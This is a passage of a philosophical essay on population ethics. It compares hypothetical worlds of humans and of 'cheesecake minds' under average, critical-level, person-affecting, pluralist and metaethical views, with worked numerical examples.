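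The average view has a much worse implication when the existing average is negative. Suppose the 10¹⁶ background lives average −5. Adding HUMAN raises the average by 0.000085, but adding ten trillion cheesecake minds at −1 raises it by about 0.004. On the average view, it would therefore be better to add the cheesecake minds than HUMAN, even though the cheesecake minds' lives would not be worth living.

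### Ways to shrink the background

An average utilitarian could count only beings who might exist in the causal future of the person choosing. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also give people who hold the same theory conflicting aims. In their example, A creates either one life at 0, which ends before B chooses, or one life at −1, which is still going when B chooses. B then creates either three lives at 5 or one life at 6. If A creates the life at 0, B ignores it and creates the single life at 6, which gives A an average of 3. If A creates the life at −1, B creates the three lives at 5 to dilute its effect on the average, which is then 3.5. So A creates the life at −1, although both A and B would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three lives at 5.

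The restriction might not help much anyway. Perhaps 10¹⁶ wild vertebrates will be born in the next century, as many as in the background population used for the table. Most of our choices will hardly affect how many of them live at each level of welfare.

Counting simple minds for less also leaves a large background. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that if mice stand in for all non-human mammals, and each counts in proportion to its cortical neurons and lifespan, the mammal background falls from 6.6 × 10¹⁷ to about 2.3 × 10¹³. That is still more than enough to flip the ranking of HUMAN and CHEESECAKE if the background's average welfare is 5. If no animals count, the background is only about 10¹¹ past humans, which is slightly too few to flip the ranking. So on the average view, whether a galaxy of mediocre cheesecake lives would be better than ten billion good human ones could depend on whether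 past animals count.

Other people could also create a background population on purpose. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives, then send proof to the average utilitarians of the Milky Way. The background average is now close to zero, so the average utilitarians start to behave like total utilitarians.

Yudkowsky's *For The People Who Are Still Alive* draws a different lesson from the size of the universe. If the universe is so big that every possible person exists somewhere, then declining to create someone here doesn't deprive them of existence, and we should focus on how well lives go. Yudkowsky asks whether the happy regions of such a universe should have ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, so that unhappy babies make up a smaller share. He is inclined to say no. He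 imagines all the happy regions doing this together, which would lower the universal average. A single civilisation that is tiny compared with the background can't do that, so his example is compatible with the convergence result. Commenters ask how our actions could matter if everyone exists regardless, and Yudkowsky admits he is confused about this.

### Not knowing who counts

The average view has even stranger implications when someone is uncertain whether others exist. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* describes Ava, who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that she is the only being in the world. She can take one point of welfare for herself or give a thousand points each to a thousand others. If the others exist, there are 10¹⁸ beings in all, and helping them raises the average by 10⁻¹². If they don't, helping herself raises it by one point. Even when that point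 is multiplied by one in a billion, the selfish option has about a thousand times the expected value. The paper adds that the same reasoning gives too little weight to the possibility that insects or simple artificial intelligences are sentient.

The same problem would arise with cheesecake minds. Suppose that MIXED contains everyone who ever exists, and you are 99% sure that its cheesecake minds are moral patients. If they are not, each human is one of ten billion instead of one of about ten trillion, so a point of welfare for a human raises the average a thousand times as much as it would if they were. To maximise the expected average, you would have to treat a benefit to one human as worth the same benefit to about eleven cheesecake minds, as if the cheesecake minds probably did not count.

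### Critical levels

On critical-level views, how much a life adds to or subtracts from the value of a world doesn't depend on who else exists. The value of a world is N × (Q − α), where N is the number of lives, Q is their average welfare and α is the critical level.

| World | Value if α = 5 | Value if α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE | 8.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| MIXED | 5.065 × 10¹³ | −9.95 × 10¹³ |
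| CHEESECAKE | 5 × 10¹³ | −10¹⁴ |
| HUMAN | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ |

With a critical level of 5, the ranking is the same as on the total view. With a critical level of 20, HUMAN ranks above both CHEESECAKE and MIXED. The order of HUMAN and CHEESECAKE reverses at a level of about 9.93, just below the welfare of each mind in CHEESECAKE. There are so many of these minds that the order depends almost entirely on whether their welfare is slightly above or slightly below the critical level. Anyone who relies on a critical level to reject CHEESECAKE therefore has to defend a fairly exact number.

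No critical level gives an acceptable ranking of HUMAN and BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE. HUMAN ranks above BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE only if the critical level is above 90, and then adding a human life with a welfare of 80 also makes the world worse.

The main drawback of a positive level is that a life can be good for its owner and still make the world worse. Each mind in CHEESECAKE has a welfare of 10 and is presumably glad to be alive, but if the level is 20, it makes things worse by 10 points. The ten trillion minds there have a total value of −10¹⁴, while a trillion minds in agony at −70 would have a total value of −9 × 10¹³. So it would be better to create a trillion tormented minds than ten trillion whose lives are worth living. Tarsney and Thomas note that Gustaf Arrhenius calls the general problem the "Strong Sadistic Conclusion": however many tormented lives we consider, adding enough lives that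 are only slightly good would be worse.

Someone unsure where to set the critical level might use a range instead, and call one world better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. With a range from 5 to 20, BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE is better than HUMAN, but neither HUMAN nor CHEESECAKE is better than the other. A range is less arbitrary than a single cut-off, but it doesn't settle the comparison that people probably care about most.

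### Variable value and inequality

Variable-value views multiply average welfare by a function of population size, Q × g(N), where g rises more and more slowly towards a limit.

The results depend on how quickly the value of extra individuals diminishes. Take g(N) = N/(N + K), which reaches half its limit when there are K individuals. If K is a billion, HUMAN scores about 73 and CHEESECAKE about 10, much as on the average view. If K is a trillion, HUMAN scores about 0.8 and CHEESECAKE about 9. The ranking reverses when K is around 70 billion, and it is hard to think of a reason to choose a K above that rather than below it.

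Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views also converge to a critical-level view as the background population grows. But no single background size is large enough for all of these views, because g, their function of population size, can be chosen to keep a view close to the total view up to any given size.

On one formula that Tarsney and Thomas discuss, inequality barely counts against MIXED, even though humans there have seven times the welfare of everyone else. The formula starts from total welfare and subtracts a penalty based on the average welfare gap between any two individuals. About 99.9% of the inhabitants of MIXED are at the same level, so the average gap is only about 0.12 points, and the penalty removes less than 1% of the total at any weight the formula allows.

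### Better for whom

Person-affecting views protect HUMAN much more firmly. Nobody lives in both HUMAN and CHEESECAKE, so neither world is better for anyone (assuming that existing can't be better for you than never existing). If the same humans live in HUMAN and MIXED, MIXED is worse for ten billion people and better for nobody. That would remain true even if the newcomers had a welfare level of 90 or were a thousand times as numerous.

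But these views protect whoever already exists, human or not. If the cheesecake minds came first, we could not justify taking their dairies on the grounds that we would create many happy humans. And if CHEESECAKE and BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE would contain different minds, a person-affecting view can't rank BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE higher, although it has just as many inhabitants and each has nine times the welfare. This is difficult to accept, particularly if someone is deciding which of the two to create.

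These views rest on the intuition of neutrality, which holds that we have reason to make people happy, but that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. This can't mean that the worlds with and without the extra person are equally good. Suppose we could add one cheesecake mind to HUMAN, with welfare of either 10 or 90. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two results would be equally good, but the second is better for the mind and worse for nobody. Defenders usually answer that the larger world is incomparable with the smaller one, or "on a par" with it, rather than equally good. They can then agree that adding the mind at 90 is better than adding it at 10 and still say that neither addition improves the world.

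### Creating a desire and satisfying it

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that we have no duty to create satisfied beings because, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good. He calls this view antifrustrationism. He considers frustrated preferences bad, but writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

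On one person-affecting view, creating a mind that wants a cheesecake and then giving it one adds no value, even if you do this ten trillion times, because the want wouldn't exist if you hadn't created the mind. Pushing humans aside to make room for such minds would frustrate preferences that the humans already have, and the new minds' satisfaction could never justify that.

The argument applies only to whether cheesecake minds should be created. Once they exist, their frustrated desires count as much as anyone's. The world is no worse for containing minds that each want a few good cakes and get them. But if each wants as much cheesecake as there could possibly be, most of what it wants will never happen, and on Fehige's view a galaxy full of such minds might be a disaster even if they all enjoyed themselves.

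Antifrustrationism can also rank HUMAN above BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE, though not for a reason that most humans would welcome. Suppose that each blissful mind has 10 points of frustration and each human has 20. The cheesecake minds then have 10¹⁴ points between them and the humans have 2 × 10¹¹. HUMAN is less bad because it is so much smaller, and an empty world would be better still. (These amounts are invented, but with a thousand times as many cheesecake minds, each would need less than a thousandth of a human's frustration to change the result.)

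### Utopia and the barren rock

The main objection to neutrality and antifrustrationism is that if creating good lives adds no value, a utopia is no better than a lifeless planet. On antifrustrationism, it is worse if anyone in it has an unsatisfied desire. It also seems that enough enjoyment for the people now alive could make up for the loss of every future generation.

A defender can reply that nobody on the rock is missing anything. People alive now also care about what comes after them, and many of their projects would lose their point if humanity were about to end, so extinction would frustrate existing desires. This may be enough to condemn extinction in practice. But we can imagine a last generation that doesn't mind, and many people would still think it a loss if nothing followed.

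The objection can also be made with a single life. Another ten good years usually make your life better, so why should good time add value when it extends a life but not when it begins one? Defenders answer that you already exist and want the ten years, whereas a possible person wants nothing. This seems a real difference, though it applies less well to someone who is too depressed to want to go on but would be very happy again by next year. Most of us think such a person has something to gain by surviving.

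Even someone who accepts all these replies gets little help in rejecting CHEESECAKE. Many people want to say that HUMAN is better than CHEESECAKE and also better than nothing. Neutrality implies neither claim, and the total view implies only the second. A critical level of 20 implies both, but it also implies that ten trillion lives worth living can be worse than a trillion lives in torment.

### When some of the minds are thwarted

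Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. This is the asymmetry in population ethics, and it matters a great deal in large populations because some of the lives are likely to be miserable.

Suppose that 0.1% of the minds in BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE never get any cheesecake and have a welfare of −50. That is ten billion minds, as many as there are humans in HUMAN. On the total view they hardly matter, since total welfare falls only from 9 × 10¹⁴ to about 8.99 × 10¹⁴. Average welfare falls from 90 to about 89.9. But if happy lives add nothing and miserable ones count in full, the value of this world is −5 × 10¹¹, and it would be better if none of its minds ever existed.

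Suffering-focused views give special priority to preventing suffering, but they differ in how much. If no amount of happiness can make up for the bad lives, BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE is a terrible world however well the other 99.9% live. If suffering only counts for more than happiness, it has to count about 1,800 times as much before the good lives in that world no longer outweigh the bad ones. In CHEESECAKE, where the good lives are at 10, the figure is about 200. So a moderate priority, such as three to one or even a hundred to one, would not make either world bad.

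Human worlds contain thwarted lives too. If 0.1% of the people in HUMAN were at −50, that would be ten million people, a thousandth of the number in BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE, so on the strictest views HUMAN would be less bad only because it has fewer victims. What cheesecake minds want may also affect how badly they suffer. A human whose career fails may still have friends and music, but a cheesecake mind without cheesecake has nothing else it cares about for its own sake. This is a reason to worry about creating minds with only one goal, and it applies equally to noble goals.

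## What value-pluralist views say

On the total, average, critical-level and person-affecting views, HUMAN never ranks above both BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE and an empty universe. Value pluralists, who think things besides welfare matter, can accept every welfare figure, including that a cheesecake mind at 90 has a better life than a human at 80, and still prefer HUMAN because it contains love and music. They have to explain how love and music could matter enough to outweigh the welfare of ten trillion minds.

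### Other things that might make a world better

G. E. Moore defended the best-known early version of pluralism in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He agreed with other utilitarians that we ought to bring about the best results, but he thought that affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty were far better than mere pleasure. Philosophers call this view ideal utilitarianism. Moore also asked readers to compare two worlds that nobody would ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and concluded that it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, beauty is an impersonal good, something that makes an outcome better beyond what it adds to anyone's welfare.

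Moore thought the value of a whole can differ greatly from the sum of the values of its parts. Pleasure might be worth little by itself, and so might a painting nobody looks at, but someone's enjoyment of the painting could be worth a great deal. If cheesecake is worthless, a baker's delight in it lacks this extra value. Some theories of welfare would conclude that the delight is less good for the baker, but on Moore's view we can leave the baker's welfare at 90 and say only that the world gains less from the delight.

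Perfectionists value excellence, which Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), takes to mean developing the capacities central to human nature, including those for knowledge and rational action. He judges rational action much more by the structure of someone's goals, such as how far they reach and how many smaller goals they organise, than by their content. By that measure, a mind that runs all of a planet's dairies for a single purpose may do better than most of us. Although its nature isn't human, it would be odd to admire such planning in humans but see no value in it in another species.

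Parfit's perfectionism focuses on the loss of the best things in life, and it gives much less credit to minds that value trivial things like cheesecake. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004, first published in 1986) describes a series of worlds from A to Z, each with more people who are all slightly worse off, ending in lives of muzak and potatoes. Parfit suggests imagining that each step destroys something, first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice. A perfectionist can say that such a loss is a change for the worse even if it brings a great net benefit to the people affected.

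This fits the cheesecake case better than Parfit's original case. Parfit later conceded that if lives in Z were poor only because they were very short, some of the best things would still exist, and the conclusion would be less repugnant. The inhabitants of BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE may live very long lives and enjoy nearly all of that time, but the best things, such as composing music, are missing from their lives.

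### How much those goods would have to be worth

The simplest pluralist formula adds the value of a world's other goods to its total welfare. CHEESECAKE has 10¹⁴ points of welfare and HUMAN has 8 × 10¹¹, so HUMAN is better only if its other goods are worth more than 9.92 × 10¹³ points. That is 9,920 points per human, or 124 times each human's welfare. For HUMAN to be better than BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE, its other goods must be worth more than 89,920 points per human. Both calculations assume for now that the cheesecake worlds contain no such goods.

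With smaller weights, the welfare of the cheesecake minds outweighs everything else, and the pluralist gets the same ranking as the total view. But with weights as large as these, human welfare hardly counts. If the other goods are worth 9,920 points per human, then increasing them by 1% would be an improvement even if each person lost 79 of their 80 points of welfare, which few music lovers would accept.

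Giving complex things large weights also solves only part of the problem. A commenter on *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* suggests valuing a one-gram steel paperclip at 1 and a one-tonne steel sculpture at a billion. A tonne of steel makes a million paperclips, so using it for the sculpture produces a thousand times as much value. Another commenter answers that this works only while the two compete for the same material. If we could make happy simple creatures out of something humans don't need, such as the carbon in the oceans, these weights would still imply that we should make as many as possible.

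A pluralist can avoid the huge figures by letting extra welfare matter less as the total grows. Suppose the value of a world's welfare is the base-10 logarithm of its total, so that each tenfold increase adds one point. HUMAN then gets 11.9 points for welfare and CHEESECAKE gets 14, so HUMAN ranks higher if its humane goods are worth more than 2.1 points. It ranks above BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE if they are worth more than about 3.05. The table shows the results if such goods are worth 5 points in any world with ten billion humans.

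| World | Logarithm of total welfare | Humane goods | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIXED | 14.0 | 5 | 19.0 |
| HUMAN | 11.9 | 5 | 16.9 |
| BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| CHEESECAKE | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 |

MIXED ranks first because it has both the humane goods and the cheesecake minds' welfare. It also beats HUMAN if we add the two kinds of value. So a pluralist who thinks cheesecake lives add any value has a reason to want humans to share the galaxy, unless the ten points that each human loses in MIXED include some of the humane goods, as they would if humans had to give up their orchestras to make room.

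How many humans a pluralist wants in the galaxy depends on whether they value the mere existence of music or the amount of it. If one thriving musical culture is enough, a million humans living among the dairies might secure nearly all of the 5 points. Someone who thinks a million is too few must think the amount of music matters, and then has to say how quickly value grows with the amount.

The logarithm has problems of its own. CHEESECAKE's total welfare is 125 times HUMAN's, so anyone who uses this formula to rank HUMAN higher must accept a 125-fold fall in welfare to keep humane goods. They would prefer ten billion people with humane goods at a welfare of 0.64 to ten billion people without them at 80. The logarithm also has no upper limit, so a large enough total still swamps humane goods. If humane goods are worth 5 points, a cheesecake world overtakes HUMAN once its total passes 8 ×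 10¹⁶, which would take about 900 trillion blissful minds.

### Upper limits and absolute priority

An upper limit on the value of welfare prevents swamping no matter how much welfare there is. Suppose a total welfare of W is worth 100 × W/(W + 10¹²) points, which approaches 100 as W grows but never reaches it. HUMAN then scores about 44 for welfare, CHEESECAKE 99.0 and BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE 99.9. If the humane goods in HUMAN are worth more than 56 points, no cheesecake world can beat it, however large or happy.

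The difference between CHEESECAKE and BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE is now less than one point. Raising ten trillion lives from 10 to 90 would therefore matter less than a fiftieth as much as the humane goods in HUMAN, which is hard to accept if you think those lives matter at all. A different curve would change the figures, but any limit low enough to protect HUMAN will make further gains in very large populations nearly worthless.

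Parfit objects to limits of this sort because one more person's agony seems as bad as the first person's, even if a trillion people are already in agony. He also thinks it implausible to apply a limit only to good lives. A defender might accept this asymmetry anyway, since many people already treat happiness and suffering differently when they consider whom to create.

The alternative to a limit is lexical priority, on which some amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of a lower one. Parfit's view that enough excellent lives outweigh any number of lesser ones has this structure. He also thinks that lesser lives never stop adding value. These claims contradict each other if we place values on a scale, because a sum that keeps growing by the same amount eventually passes any fixed point. He concludes that we can't represent such values with numbers.

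Parfit has independent reasons for thinking that value is imprecise. A career as a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than a career as a fairly successful writer, and also neither better nor worse than one as a slightly more successful writer, even though the second writing career is plainly better than the first. These comparisons could not all be true if each career had an exact value. Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* argues that appealing to imprecision still leaves Parfit with objectionable implications.

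Strict priority also has trouble with risk. Suppose we can either raise everyone in CHEESECAKE from 10 to 90 for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the last human culture. If no amount of cheesecake welfare can equal that culture, and the value of a chance of saving it is proportional to its probability, however small, we should take the chance. To avoid this conclusion, a pluralist has to say that small enough chances don't count or that some amount of welfare can equal the culture in value.

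### Priority for minds with humane values

*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* gives priority to certain kinds of mind. It develops an earlier proposal called ideal consequentialism, which borrows from Moore the idea of promoting a wide range of ideals, such as knowledge, love and friendship. Under one of the earlier proposal's axioms, a world that contains "moral beings", and in which everyone has a life worth living, is better than any world without moral beings. Cheesecake minds presumably aren't moral beings, so a universe containing only one human, with a welfare of 1, would be better than BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE.

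Unlike Moore's view, ideal consequentialism gives no value to beauty that nobody appreciates. On this proposal, a lifeless world full of statues is no better than any other lifeless world. Making a paperclip maximiser pretend to have friends also adds no value, because friendship has value only between beings who care about it. Promoting friendship means creating minds that want it and helping them get it.

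*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* keeps the priority and adds that creating a mind is good in itself only if the mind has humane values and will live a good life without doing too much harm to others. Benefits to others can justify creating a mind that doesn't meet these conditions, as they might with a pet. Once a mind exists, its welfare counts whatever it values. So the proposal ranks HUMAN above both cheesecake worlds but doesn't entitle the humans in MIXED to neglect their neighbours.

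One commenter compares this attitude to that of a ruler who wants more happy nobles and keeps the peasants just happy enough to prevent a revolt. The reply is that the ruler's peasants already exist. If we decide not to create someone, we slight nobody. This seems right, but it makes the proposal mostly a view about creating lives. It leaves unclear whether the ten trillion lives in MIXED, all worth living, make that world any better.

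The proposal has a problem when some lives are bad. Suppose that humans with a total welfare of 50 are better than happy animals with a total of 100. Creating the happy animals along with suffering animals at −75 seems acceptable, because the sum is 25. If we replace the happy animals with the humans, the priority for humane values makes the swap look like an improvement. But the sum is now −25, so the new population wouldn't be worth creating.

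*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* deals with this by stipulating that a population with a negative total can never be better than one with a positive total. The essay acknowledges that this has an odd consequence. If the humans can't help the suffering animals, they could still improve matters by creating enough happy animals to bring the total above zero, although this would do nothing for the ones in pain. The essay also considers giving humane values more weight, but rejects this because it would allow large harms to animals for small human gains.

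Another commenter raises two more serious objections. The first is that if minds with humane values always come first, we would have to prefer one happy human to a quadrillion happy mice. The second concerns the stipulation about totals. Suppose that creating one happy human, whose welfare is less than 50, also means creating animals with a total welfare of −50. In an otherwise empty universe, the total is negative, so the result is worse than nothing. But if happy animals with a total welfare of 100 already exist, even in another supercluster of galaxies, the overall total stays positive and the human's priority makes the same act an improvement. The average view has a similar problem, because it makes the value of creating someone depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Pluralists often hope to avoid such results.

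The reply to both objections is that not creating an animal is very different from harming one. Anyone who accepts this can decline to create a trillion happy mice and still refuse to hurt a single mouse for a human's benefit. This answers part of the first objection but doesn't explain why a distant population should affect whether creating the human is good. According to another part of the essay, populations we can't affect should have no bearing on our decisions, and this view is hard to reconcile with a rule about totals.

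The commenter would rather drop the priority and say that humans are capable of much more welfare than mice. If one human is capable of as much welfare as a million mice, we would have little reason to replace people with mice, because mice are not a million times cheaper to keep. This is a sensible answer for mice, but it can't justify ranking HUMAN above BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE, where each individual has more welfare.

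### What a second identical galaxy adds

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE in a second galaxy. If the copies have experiences of their own, the total view implies that the two galaxies together are twice as good as one. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) raises a similar question about single lives, asking whether enabling the same life N times is roughly N times as valuable as enabling it once, or only about as valuable. Kent suspects that the best we can hope for in future population ethics is a "dappled" view that combines insights from many perspectives, which sounds much like pluralism.

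Many people would prefer ten equally happy individuals to all be different. We can represent this preference by supposing that each copy adds a fixed fraction of the value the previous one added. If the fraction is a half, a second identical galaxy adds half as much value as the first and a third adds a quarter, so any number of identical galaxies is worth less than two different ones. If the fraction is nine-tenths, any number of identical galaxies is worth less than ten different ones.

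The discount is much less attractive when we are choosing whom to rescue. Suppose you can save either eleven people who are exactly alike or ten who are all different. The eleven can point out that there are more of them and that each has just as much to lose. Hardly anyone would say, either, that a second galaxy full of suffering, identical to the first, is only half as bad. So variety seems to matter when we ask which lives we should want to exist, and much less when we ask how to treat those who already do.

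Part of the appeal of variety comes from our own lives. If you have forgotten eating an ice cream yesterday, you can still happily eat the same flavour today. Watching a great film again after forgetting it seems more of a waste, and a composer would be appalled to learn that she had forgotten a song and spent a month writing it again. We might extend this to populations by asking which population you would choose if you had to live all of its lives, one after another. Most humans would want a good mixture. The baker would choose whichever lives produced the most cheesecake and wouldn't object to ten trillion similar ones. This method therefore gives us little reason to think that variety is good independently of whether creatures like us enjoy it.

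Variety doesn't always favour humane values. If there is already one human galaxy, a cheesecake galaxy might add more variety than a second human one. Sociable minds also have to share many preferences to get along, so a population of hermits, each obsessed with something different, could be more varied than any human society. Someone who valued variety alone might even want to create a few psychopaths and isolate them. Most pluralists would presumably count only variety among things that already have some value, so they would still need a list of those things.

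### Whether most futures fall far short

The more things a pluralist values, the more ways a future can go wrong. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), that most futures that look wonderful would still miss most of the value we could achieve. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are all very happy and free, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. Even if its inhabitants were content and noticed nothing wrong, such a world might be far too small, give its digital minds much worse lives than they could have had, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural.

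The essay measures the value of futures with gambles. The best feasible future is roughly one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways things might go. Another future is worth half as much if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, and they claim that few futures would be mostly great unless people deliberately aimed at the best.

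They argue that the value of a future may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose that six factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because one factor scores so low. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03, and only about one future in a thousand scores above 0.48.

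Multiplying the scores for different goods stops welfare from outweighing everything else. If BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE scores 1 for happiness and 0.01 for friendship, its value can't exceed 0.01 however happy its inhabitants are. If it scored zero for friendship, nothing else in that world would count, so relieving everybody's pain wouldn't make it better. This is even harder to accept than lexical priority for humane goods.

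The pessimistic result also depends on how low the factors can go. If the five factors range only from 0.5 to 1, the expected product is about 0.24, nearly eight times as high. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the original numbers only as a toy model. In their example, a person whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression may be much closer in wellbeing to the average person than to someone with a similar life but without that problem. This is a good reason to think some flaws do disproportionate damage. It is much less clear whether a shortage of friendship would do the same among minds that don't want friends.

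Their other main argument is that most ways of valuing the future are "fussy", meaning few futures come close to the best by their standards. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, a future confined to the Milky Way achieves about one twenty-billionth of the possible value, because we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Using all of them wouldn't be enough to come close to the best future, because the best use of matter and energy is probably much better than nearly any other use.

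If value has an upper limit, a civilisation can get close to that limit without doing everything right. But this helps little if the limit applies to the universe as a whole and the universe is full of other civilisations, because anything humans do then makes only a small difference to the total. Over such a small range, value rises in nearly a straight line, so the view is about as hard to satisfy as it would be without the limit.

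The remaining option is to apply the limit to the difference that humanity makes. If we limit the value of the good things and count the bad things separately, then on a natural way of setting the numbers, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars falls short of a mostly great future if just one star's worth of resources goes to something bad. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced by good galaxies, would become mostly great with the addition of a single common-sense utopia around one star. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this too strange to accept, though it is perhaps no stranger than what the fussy views imply.

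These arguments assume that we can compare any two futures and that the comparisons obey the standard axioms for gambles. Parfit's imprecise view doesn't satisfy that assumption, so the arguments don't apply to it. The essay also sets aside the possibility that some people will aim at the best outcome and trade with those who don't. Its conclusion is hard to believe in some cases. If a wonderful future is worth less than half of the best one, then a 60% chance of the best with a 40% chance of extinction is better than the wonderful future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this isn't intuitive, and add that it could be wrong to take the gamble even if it were better.

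Like the total view, this argument makes HUMAN look like a failure too, although a pluralist can still rank it above the cheesecake worlds.

### Whether alien goods count

A list of values such as love, music and friendship is obviously human. Two writers on AI risk, who want the future to be much stranger than that list suggests, have sorted possible futures into seven grades.

| Grade | What it takes |
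|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilisations |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
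| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

A galaxy of cheesecake minds probably belongs under "conscious meh". HUMAN does too if the grade is read literally, because ten billion people wouldn't come close to filling the reachable universe. The grade covers everything from a future no better than nothing to one just short of a universe full of happy people, so two readers could agree that BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE belongs there and still disagree enormously about how good it is.

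The same writers distinguish aliens that would turn whole galaxies into something nearly worthless, and might be conscious while doing it, from aliens that would love things unlike anything humans love, but in a way we could rightly celebrate. They guess, with little confidence, that there are more of the second kind. They also think it plausible that the universe would be better for containing a civilisation of unfeeling crystals, if the crystals had a remarkable history and were interesting to talk to. They think we can welcome strange values and still prefer some to others. Someone who values diversity should be happier to hear that a galaxy will hold a friendly and varied alien civilisation than that it will become paperclips.

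It isn't obvious which sort the cheesecake minds are. They want something worthless, but they also know a great deal of chemistry, run planets and keep treaties. On Hurka's measure these are real excellences, so the cheesecake worlds should get some credit. If we give BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE 2 points for knowledge and achievement on the logarithmic scale, the goods in HUMAN have to be worth about 5.05 instead of 3.05 to beat it. Ideal consequentialism would probably give no credit, because the minds value knowledge only as a means. Requiring minds to value knowledge for its own sake is demanding for humans too, since much of our best science came from people who mainly wanted to win a war or cure a disease.

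Suppose the minds spend their lives arranging magnetic fields into patterns as intricate as a fugue, which no human can sense. If a pluralist's list of goods includes music but not beauty in general, these patterns may add nothing. If it includes beauty in any form, they might be worth as much as Haydn's quartets, but only the minds themselves can tell whether the patterns are any good. Minds that spend their lives baking cheesecake could likewise claim that only they can judge its beauty.

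## By whose standard the values are trivial

If only minds that value cheesecake can judge its beauty, those minds could also call our values trivial. They would see a string quartet as a waste of time that the players could have spent making cake. They could make the same objections to a galaxy full of concert halls that we make to one full of dairies.

Views that count only welfare face the same challenge. The baker doesn't care about welfare for its own sake, even its own welfare, so it would rank the four worlds by how much cheesecake they contain. If CHEESECAKE and BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE contain equal amounts, it would be indifferent between them but would prefer a lifeless galaxy with one more cheesecake.

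### Whether anyone is making a mistake

Moral realists think there are truths about what matters that don't depend on what anyone cares about. Parfit, who was a realist, contrasts two remarks. An England fan says that something good happened today because England beat Spain. A Spanish fan who called the result bad would not be saying anything false. Someone else hears that several people have survived a shipwreck and says that this is great news. Parfit thinks this second remark does more than express an attitude. If the worth of music is like the worth of those lives, the baker is mistaken to deny that music has worth, however clever the baker is.

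But we can't tell from realism alone which side is mistaken. Sharon Street, in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), argues that natural selection shaped our values without regard to any objective moral truth, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched it. The baker could use this argument against us. We could answer that a programmer probably gave the baker its love of cheesecake, but neither origin seems to have much to do with truth. Richard Chappell argues in *Knowing What Matters (draft)* (2011) that Parfit concedes too much to sceptics of this kind. A realist might instead trust our deepest convictions without first proving that their causes were reliable. That may be reasonable, but the baker could do the same with its own convictions.

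Subjectivists think that calling something trivial only reports or expresses the speaker's attitude. On this view the baker and the human are like the rival football fans, and neither has made a mistake.

Constructivists think that your reasons for action depend on what follows from your own values, once you know the facts and have removed any contradictions. You can therefore be wrong about your reasons, but only by your own standards. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, add that some moral judgments follow from every possible set of values. If so, the baker may have to respect humans, though it is hard to see how being an agent could commit it to valuing Haydn. Humean constructivists, such as Street, deny that any substantive values follow from every set. Maclure defends a Humean version that gives shared history a role in the development of morality. That history might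 explain why humans agree as much as they do, but the baker has no part in it.

| Position | What we can tell the baker | Standing of the claim that HUMAN is better than BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | One of us is mistaken | True or false for everyone, but hard to establish |
| Kantian constructivism | You have reason to respect us | Binds the baker only if it follows from being an agent |
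| Humean constructivism | Cheesecake is trivial by our values | True for those whose values support it |
| Subjectivism | We don't care about cheesecake | Reports or expresses the pluralist's attitude |

Parfit thinks that if there are no objective truths about value, nothing matters. Street replies in the collection *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016) that things can matter without mattering in his sense. This seems right, since a mother doesn't love her son any less when she learns that her love gives a stranger no reason to love him. So a pluralist who gives up realism can still prefer HUMAN and act on that preference, but can't say that the baker has overlooked something.

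### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Street's 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" discusses what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, imagined agents with bizarre but consistent values who make no mistakes of fact or logic. A well-known example is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants to torture people for fun. If reasons depend on an agent's own values, Caligula seems to have good reason to torture people, and critics think this refutes constructivism.

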